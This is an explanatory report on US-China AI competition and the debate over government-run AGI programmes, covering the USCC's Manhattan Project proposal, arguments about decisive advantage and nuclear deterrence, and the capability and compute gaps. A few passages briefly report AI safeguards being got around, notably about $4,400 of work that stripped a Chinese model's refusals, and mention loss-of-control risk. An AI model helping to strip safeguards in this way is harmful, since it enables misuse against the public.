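# US-China AI competition and the debate over state-backed AI development

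## Terms, actors and the forms that state backing can take

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, to secure the chips it runs on, and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Private companies do most of the building in both countries. But since 2024, influential figures in the United States have argued that the American government should fund or even run a programme to reach advanced AI before China does. Opponents answer that such a programme would provoke China, weaken safety, and raise the risk of war or of a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

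American developers have invested in ever larger models that need enormous computing power. China, short of the best chips, has organised its AI development around sharing models openly and spreading them quickly through the economy, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional advisory commission. Luong leaves open whether China chose that course or was forced into it.

### What the two countries compete over

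The contest centres on frontier models, which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines as the most capable AI models available at a given time. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. Developers train a model by running it over huge collections of text, images or other data until it learns patterns and can make predictions. Using the trained model on new tasks is called inference.

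Training and inference both take compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. People usually measure training compute by the number of operations a run takes, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* observes that laws most often define frontier models by that number. In Luong's figures for 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. This ratio compares the compute used rather than the models' ability, since better methods can get more out of the same chips.

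Compute is also the part of the contest that a government can most easily control, because so few firms supply it. Nvidia and its competitors design the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Governments use export controls, which are rules that restrict sales abroad, to limit access to this supply chain.

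Finished models are harder to restrict. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Developers can also copy part of a closed model's ability at low cost through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The technique is old and its uses are mostly legitimate, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to distil their models on a large scale.

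AI's economic uses include answering customers, writing software and running factories. The Pentagon's Project Maven has used machine learning since 2017 to identify people and objects in drone video, and general-purpose models have since made more military uses possible. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public and given it to selected companies so that they could repair their own software. Finding flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit them, which is a large part of why security officials care about what looks like a commercial product.

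### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Some definitions are more demanding. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the advisory body for which Luong writes, defined AGI in 2024 as systems that at least match humans in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition is much stricter than the first. An AI that could take over most office work would meet the more moderate definition, and might meet the Commission's first condition, while still performing worse than the best mathematicians or generals. A programme "to acquire AGI" therefore has a different goal, and perhaps a very different cost, depending on which standard its funders have in mind.

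English speakers commonly translate a term in Chinese policy documents as "artificial general intelligence". Luong prefers "general AI", because the documents use the term for broadly capable systems and tie them to goals such as manufacturing productivity, without setting human intelligence as the standard. A Chinese plan that appears in English translation to promise AGI may promise something much more modest.

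Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human across nearly all cognitive tasks. The term has recently become a label in Washington as well. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the new task force, led by the director of national intelligence, would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force's name does not imply that its members expect superintelligence in the strict sense.

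### From grants to nationalisation

State-backed development is AI development that a government pays for, directs, owns or removes obstacles to. Its forms range roughly from those that give officials little control over what developers build to those that give them nearly complete control.

Research grants and procurement are among the weakest forms of state backing. A government pays universities and public institutes to do research, or it buys AI services from companies as it buys other software. Under procurement contracts with the US government, for example, Anthropic supplied its Claude models for uses including classified work, on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon objected to those conditions. The resulting conflict shows that the ordering by strength is only rough, because a government can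 put heavy pressure on a supplier without owning any part of it.

A government can also make land, permits and power for data centres quicker or cheaper to get, without being involved in the models themselves. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, a discount large enough to be close to a subsidy.

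Subsidies, loans and equity stakes shift part of the cost or risk to the state. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators, working with the House Select Committee on China, concluded that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute were helping leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), a comparison of government approaches, calls such a heavy state presence in private markets "State-Corporate Fusion". The United States has moved some way in the same direction by taking a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump spoke warmly in June 2026 of making the public a partner in the AI companies, an idea he shared with Senator Bernie Sanders.

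However, a government can own part of a company without funding it. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about OpenAI giving the government shares. This arrangement would transfer wealth from the company to the state. It might be a good way to share the gains from AI, but it would not by itself help anyone build AI faster, and the government would own part of a firm it also has to regulate.

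In a consortium, governments and companies pool money, staff and chips, and share control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme et al., 2025) proposes a research partnership of "AI bridge powers", in effect middle powers outside the US-China contest, and argues that it could produce frontier models. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), sets out a looser design in which one or more corporations with shareholders from many countries would build AGI, either within a framework defined by a government or in partnership with the government.

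A government-run project goes further by putting a single effort to build AGI or superintelligence under state command. The best-known proposal is the Commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats direct government control of a single project as the extreme end of what Washington might do, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. A group of states could also run such a project together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* compares a US-only project with regulated private development and a UN-led project, and tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States.

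Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of the companies. Ackerman (2026) demands this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also mentions "potential nationalization", though the Cairo Review reads it as contingency planning. Nationalisation and a government-run project can each exist without the other, though people often associate them. The Manhattan Project relied on contractors such as DuPont, which remained private, and a state that owned several AI companies could let them compete.

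The state can also gain control over companies without buying or financing them, which the Cairo Review calls "soft nationalization". An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models before release, with a 30-day period, but did not require licences. The same summer, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review expects American labs to stay private but to operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure. It argues that the Chinese state has little need to seize companies because it can already steer them through procurement, model registration and the allocation of compute, and that seizing them might drive away the best researchers.

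People who disagree about "state-backed AI" often mean different forms of it. Its supporters may also want it for different reasons. The Commission wanted to beat China to AGI, while Ackerman wants to take a dangerous technology away from a few rich men. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats calls for central management and public ownership as the same recurring mistake. But someone can consistently favour faster permits and oppose a government-run laboratory. Evidence that cheap electricity gets data centres built does not show that officials could manage frontier research.

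Even the Commission's proposal was vague on this point. The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests state command, but according to the news report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and offered no specific investment strategy. Some readers took the proposal for a consortium, and others for a much stronger form of state backing.

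### The main actors

- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Congress created it in October 2000, as USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) recounts, and it can recommend laws but not make them. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, describes its stance on China as generally hardline.
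- The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence.
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and inherited Manhattan Project sites such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.
- The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for military use.
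- The House Select Committee on China, under the Republican John Moolenaar, investigates and publicises Chinese conduct. Its work includes the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on American companies' use of Chinese models.
- The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Nvidia, which designs the chips most of them want, is a political actor in its own right.
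- The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025.
- China's State Council, the country's cabinet, sets national AI policy, including the broad development plan of 2017 and the "AI+ Initiative" of 2025.

### Chronology, June 2024 to December 2026

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that predicts a US government AGI project.
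- November 19, 2024: The Commission makes an AGI programme its top recommendation to Congress, as MeriTalk reports.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a sign, in Luong's view, that Chinese labs can approach the frontier despite export controls.
- August 2025: The State Council issues the AI+ Initiative, which makes widespread adoption the organising principle of Chinese AI policy.
- May 2026: The American and Chinese presidents meet in Beijing, with a possible dialogue on frontier AI on the table, according to the Cairo Review.
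- June 2026: President Trump's executive order creates the voluntary route for government access to models before release.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department issues a rule on remote access to American AI technology, as *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports.
- November 2026: Washington and Beijing are moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).
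- Early December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells Congress that the company broke no trade laws over restricted chips that reached China.

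## The argument for a government programme to build AGI first

A government-run project needs more justification than grants or faster permits, because it costs more and is harder to undo. Its advocates seldom set out their reasoning step by step, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. Whoever reaches AGI or superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival, including rivals with nuclear weapons.
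2. China will try to get there.
3. Private companies cannot supply the necessary security, electricity and coordination on their own.
4. A programme led by the United States would get there before China and would use the result better.

Without the third premise, the argument supports only American leadership in AI, not a government programme. Someone who accepts the other three premises could settle for export controls, faster permits and some large contracts. The first premise makes the argument urgent. If coming second in AI were like coming second in commercial aircraft, a country could catch up later, and few people would accept wartime spending or extra danger to finish early.

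### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He forecast in the chapter *IV. The Project* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he called this mainly a prediction. He expected officials to step in once they understood what the companies were building, much as Congress moved from inaction on Covid to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks in early 2020. He also expected them to act late, as the government had with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter about the bomb in 1939, the government formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

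The project he had in mind is looser than the comparison with the atomic bomb project suggests, somewhere between a consortium and a government-run project. AI labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which would deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. As of December 2026, the dates he predicted have not yet passed. The government has its Super Intelligence Force and a voluntary arrangement that lets it see models before release, but the leading labs are still separate private companies.

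Aschenbrenner also argues from the third premise that the project is the only sane option. He suggests that security alone would be reason enough. If stealing a model became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, probably no private company could prevent it without extensive help from American agencies, and researchers would have to accept vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He also objects to chief executives holding what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction, and he doubts that competing firms would slow down together when a safety problem appeared. He is "not confident that a government project would be competent" in such a crisis, but he thinks leaving it to start-ups would be worse.

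His second premise is an assumption. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that Americans should plan on a full Chinese AGI effort, because Beijing will notice the same leaps in capability that Washington does. China could then make adequate chips, build power plants faster than the United States, and steal the algorithms. His fourth premise is partly about safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to check whether its systems were under control, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly rush ahead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits.

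The argument works only if China is strong enough to threaten the United States but weak enough for the United States to beat comfortably. Aschenbrenner tries to resolve this tension through secrecy. He thinks that better American algorithms may soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, provided that China does not steal them. But according to a summary of his essays by Axios (2024), he also warned in June 2024 that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026 at the latest. If he was right about the leaks, a project that starts in 2027 will have fewer secrets left to protect and a smaller lead to use for safety work.

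### Leading without a government project

Other advocates also want the lead in AI but would let companies build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use powerful AI to become militarily superior, and would offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. In "The AGI Entente Delusion", the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

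Amodei's argument works with a weaker first premise, since even a temporary lead would help if the coalition used it to win over other countries. It does not depend on the third premise. His more recent essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), raises a doubt about the fourth, because he finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for such power, which a democracy would still have to use well after winning the race.

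Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He argued that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI. He asked for tighter security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. Under his proposal, the government would help with all of this while private companies continued to build the models. OpenAI followed up in November with a blueprint that called for more government funding.

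Altman and Amodei run companies that would benefit from such policies, and Aschenbrenner invests in AI. These interests are a reason to check their premises carefully, but they do not make the premises false.

### The Commission's proposal and its defenders

The first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which reached Congress on November 19, 2024, was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. The Commission recommended giving the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Agencies could then commit to buying over several years, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a data centre. The Commission also recommended a "DX rating" for items in the AI ecosystem. This is the top priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System,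 which puts urgent government orders ahead of other orders.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that that rating would put the government first in line for every GPU Nvidia sold, the GPUs already in American data centres, the models themselves, and ordinary industrial equipment such as electrical transformers. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought that this priority, combined with open-ended funding, came close to government command over any resource the programme needed. So although the Commission spoke of public-private partnerships, its second measure would give officials a great deal of control over private companies' customers and schedules.

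All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and they placed this proposal among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations. Because they voted on the whole report, the result does not show how closely each of them had examined this proposal. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, later said he had proposed the idea to his colleagues.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, defended the proposal on the first two premises. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong quotes him as saying that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". But as an example of what a partnership might do, he suggested quicker permits for data centres, which Congress could grant without a Manhattan Project.

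Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, spoke to Axios early in 2025, after DeepSeek's latest models had surprised many Americans. Kuiken said the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also used contracts with industry. He said the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

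When asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese. He granted that there would be risks to confront, but his answer addressed who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it. The recommendation itself does not mention safety. Schriver did not think the administration was "completely allergic to regulations" in this field, and worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

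The advocates therefore share a conclusion about American leadership while relying on the premises to different degrees:

| Advocate | 1. Decisive advantage | 2. China will try | 3. Companies cannot do it alone | 4. A US-led effort wins and uses it better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Needed; a lead of months might be enough | Assumed | Needed, above all for security | Needed, and depends on keeping secrets |
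| Amodei | A temporary lead is enough | Needed, for China or another autocracy | Not needed | Needed, for a coalition of democracies |
| Altman | Needed only in the sense that leaders set the rules | Needed | Needed only for infrastructure and some security | Needed, with companies doing the building |
| The Commission | Needed | Needed; Helberg asserts it | Needed for money and scarce supplies | Needed |

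### Objections to the Commission's evidence

Ball expected the 800-page report to explain such a large proposal, but found no explanation. Its detailed chapter on technological competition notes that the United States leads in many areas but contains no argument for a crash programme. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared only in the recommendation. He suspected that someone had inserted the text as a trial balloon, partly because of its odd wording. The version he quoted says AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, while the Commission's executive summary uses "surpass".

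The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. The report mentions AGI only in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also found basic errors. The report refers to a "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. Congress could not use the report's two-part definition of AGI to tell when the programme had succeeded.

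Lovely cited the "missile gap" as a precedent. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped justify a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. The case shows that a false belief about a rival can drive policy for years, but not that the belief about China is false.

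The Commission's silence is weak evidence because its members receive classified briefings, and a secret Chinese programme would not show up in public documents. But Kuiken's explanation does not appeal to secret knowledge. He told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. That attitude can justify better intelligence and some cheap precautions, but it is a weak basis for a race that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, especially as informed observers disagree with Helberg. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

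Ball doubted the fourth premise too. He wrote that the United States might not win a race between state-run programmes, because China could build power and substations quickly and put its scattered chips into one enormous data centre, but had not yet made that effort. On this view, an American crash programme could lead China to concentrate its resources. Some of Ball's other doubts now look weaker. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and AI has advanced very quickly since then. But he also asked how sure anyone could be that such models would bring a decisive military advantage, and faster progress does not answer that question.

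### Would the first country gain a decisive advantage?

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best humans and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, a country might make a century of military progress in under ten years. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

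Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, and it could respond to defeat on the battlefield, or the approach of defeat, by destroying American cities. So even a 30-year lead in tanks, aircraft and drones would not let the United States dictate terms to China unless it also removed China's ability to retaliate after an attack, known as its second-strike capability. Aschenbrenner accepts this and argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He expects the leading country to win without suffering significant casualties.

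AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear state has to destroy all of its weapons, which puts the attacker at a large disadvantage. In Aschenbrenner's own example of good missile defence, Israel and its allies intercepted about 99% of some 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. On those figures about three got through, and three nuclear warheads could kill millions of people.

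If a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one independently, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To raise it to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each weapon. Real weapons would not fail independently. If an attacker could disable the whole arsenal at once, for example through the network that transmits launch orders, one success would be enough. But the attacker would have to rely on a method that nobody could fully test in advance, and a mistake could ruin the whole plan.

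James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a 2025 RAND volume on AGI and international security that a rival's countermeasures would preserve nuclear deterrence. As in the Cold War, a state that fears for its submarines can build more warheads, spread them among mobile launchers and hide them among decoys. These steps are often cheaper than the means of defeating them, because only a few of the defender's weapons need to survive. The defender would also have its own AI, which might be a year or two behind the leader's and still be very useful for finding weaknesses in the defender's forces.

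Advocates reply that the rival would run out of time to protect its forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of a United States that had perfected intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its forces before the other could exploit a new weakness, but automated military research could take away that time. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, for instance, navies would face a century's worth of advances in a decade, while new submarines take years to build and have to stay hidden for decades.

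AI Frontiers adds that AI might lower production costs so far that the leading country could afford very large military projects, while a country with weaker AI could not build countermeasures fast enough. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that AI able to automate AI research could give the first country with it an expanding lead in both attack and defence. A gap of a few months might then widen while the follower was trying to close it.

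These replies show that the first premise could be true, but not that it is likely in the form Aschenbrenner needs. The leader would have to turn faster research into sensors in the sea, interceptors in the field and drones near the right launchers, which means mining the materials and then manufacturing, transporting and testing the equipment. It would also have to finish before its rival noticed and added warheads or decoys, or put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow this down, and he relies mostly on hacking and small drone swarms when he suggests that a lead of only months might be decisive. These would be quicker to deploy than a missile shield, but they would still have to reach every weapon the rival could use to retaliate.

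Another objection concerns how technologies change military power. In "Engines of Power", the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electricity and computers. Using electricity as their main case, they argue that such technologies affect armed forces broadly but after a long delay, because the benefits come through better industry and many secondary inventions. The countries that gain most are those with a strong industrial base in the technology, which may not be the countries where it first appeared. Ball similarly observed that armies depend on electricity for factories, logistics and communications, yet nobody thinks of it as a weapon, and a "Manhattan Project for electricity" sounds odd.

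If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build AGI gains much less than the first to use it widely. A crash programme that gathers the best researchers at a secret site might even slow adoption. The Commission has since published work that supports this view. Luong argues that Chinese factories using AI generate industrial data that improves it further, and that open models reduce the computing power this requires. China could build a lasting advantage this way even if American controls kept it short of the chips for training the largest models.

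Aschenbrenner would answer that AGI, unlike electricity, could work out its own uses. People needed decades to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas AGI could design new machines, write the software and plan the reorganisation itself. This is the best reason to doubt the comparison. AGI with these abilities would shorten any delay caused by a lack of ideas or skilled engineers, but it would do less to shorten delays from construction, field trials, budgets and military habit. Ding and Dafoe's history is therefore a good guide to the AI that companies sell now, but a less certain one to superintelligence. The Commission asked Congress for AGI but never said whether it expected the military advantage to come from AGI itself or from something much more powerful that might follow.

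### The recommendations of 2025 and 2026

The Commission did not publicly repeat its call for an AGI programme in 2025. The public technology proposals in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) cover biotechnology, chips, quantum computing, industrial finance and drone manufacturing. The Commission suggested that Chinese customers should only be able to use advanced AI chips by renting access through the cloud. However, its eighth recommendation, on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", is in a classified annex and could include an AGI programme.

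The Commission later applied its 2024 reasoning to quantum technology. It proposed a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, and wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will gain a "likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". For this recommendation, it presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break today's encryption and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had asked his colleagues to think about AGI in the same way, but this time the Commission stated openly that it was making a presumption. It also specified that it wanted results in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science, so Congress would have a better idea of what it was paying for.

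In 2026 the Commission's emphasis moved towards data and the use of AI. Its annual report of November 18 has one chapter on how China turns data into an economic and military asset, and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI programme. The Commission wants independent security checks before Americans use Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. A "US Data Initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages its data.

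Two of the commissioners who had defended the AGI programme now lead the Commission. USCC lists Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair in 2026. Kuiken had already described the new priority in August, after leading the Commission's first visit to China in seven years. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that draws on Reuters reporting, he said China had spent five years learning to combine, label and refine its data and get it quickly to the organisations that could use it. He wanted Congress to write a national data strategy and called this the Commission's most important recommendation.

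## How far apart the two countries are and what Beijing is trying to build

The case for a government project assumes that China is close behind the United States and trying to reach AGI first. How close China is depends on the measure. In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind on most broad tests, but Chinese companies owned only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. Beijing's aims are harder to establish because much of the evidence is consistent with more than one aim.

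### Model capability

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from an American company. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A lag measured in months is imprecise because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 158 in June, and a Chinese model scores 154 in July. The lag is six months if measured from the last American model it has beaten, but one month if measured from the first one still ahead of it. A smooth line through the American scores would give a lag of about three and a half months. scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the smooth line.

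According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise would take nearly seven months rather than four.

Government testers get similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that model, released in June, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking, which puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security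 Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whose testimony includes a chart from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put the general lag at "several months or more" in April.

The gap also varies by task. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for coding web interfaces, which The Wire China (2026) called a first for a Chinese model. K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine, while the best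 American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Chinese models have since improved at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China cite an American developer's finding from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. Five months is only slightly shorter than six, but anyone can download Zhipu's model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees also report that an estimated $4,400 of work cut the model's refusal rate from roughly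 95% to between 3% and 6%.

Percentages make the overall gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at about 3% in October and calls that the lowest on record. These figures cannot form a single trend, since Bloomberg Intelligence's "record low" in June was more than twice the Stanford figure reported in April. Small percentages can also hide large differences. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, their scores are about 3% apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

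CAISI's general comparison covers publicly released models, so it leaves out any that American labs haven't released. China's lag may also be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned on November 27 that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Compute and chips

Estimates of China's compute differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI has estimated who owns the leading AI chips, while its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where the chips end up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) focuses on the rented chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia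 H100 chip.

| Estimate | China's compute | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese companies, without smuggled chips |
| Epoch AI, by location | About 10% since 2022, against 72% for the US | Chips that ended up in each country, including those China makes |
| ChinaTalk | About an eighth of the world total, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign chips rented through the cloud |
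| King | Under 5% of the US total in 2026 | Owned chips only; rented ones could add more than 60% |

The ownership figure involves some guesswork. Epoch AI infers most Chinese purchases from the models of chip sold, such as those that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules. Smuggled chips might make up a third of China's total, but Epoch AI's estimate of their number ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. But even ChinaTalk's broad count puts China's share of the world's AI compute at one-eighth. China's chips are also in smaller clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

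China is unlikely to close this gap soon by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which multiply to the roughly hundredfold lead behind the 1% estimate.

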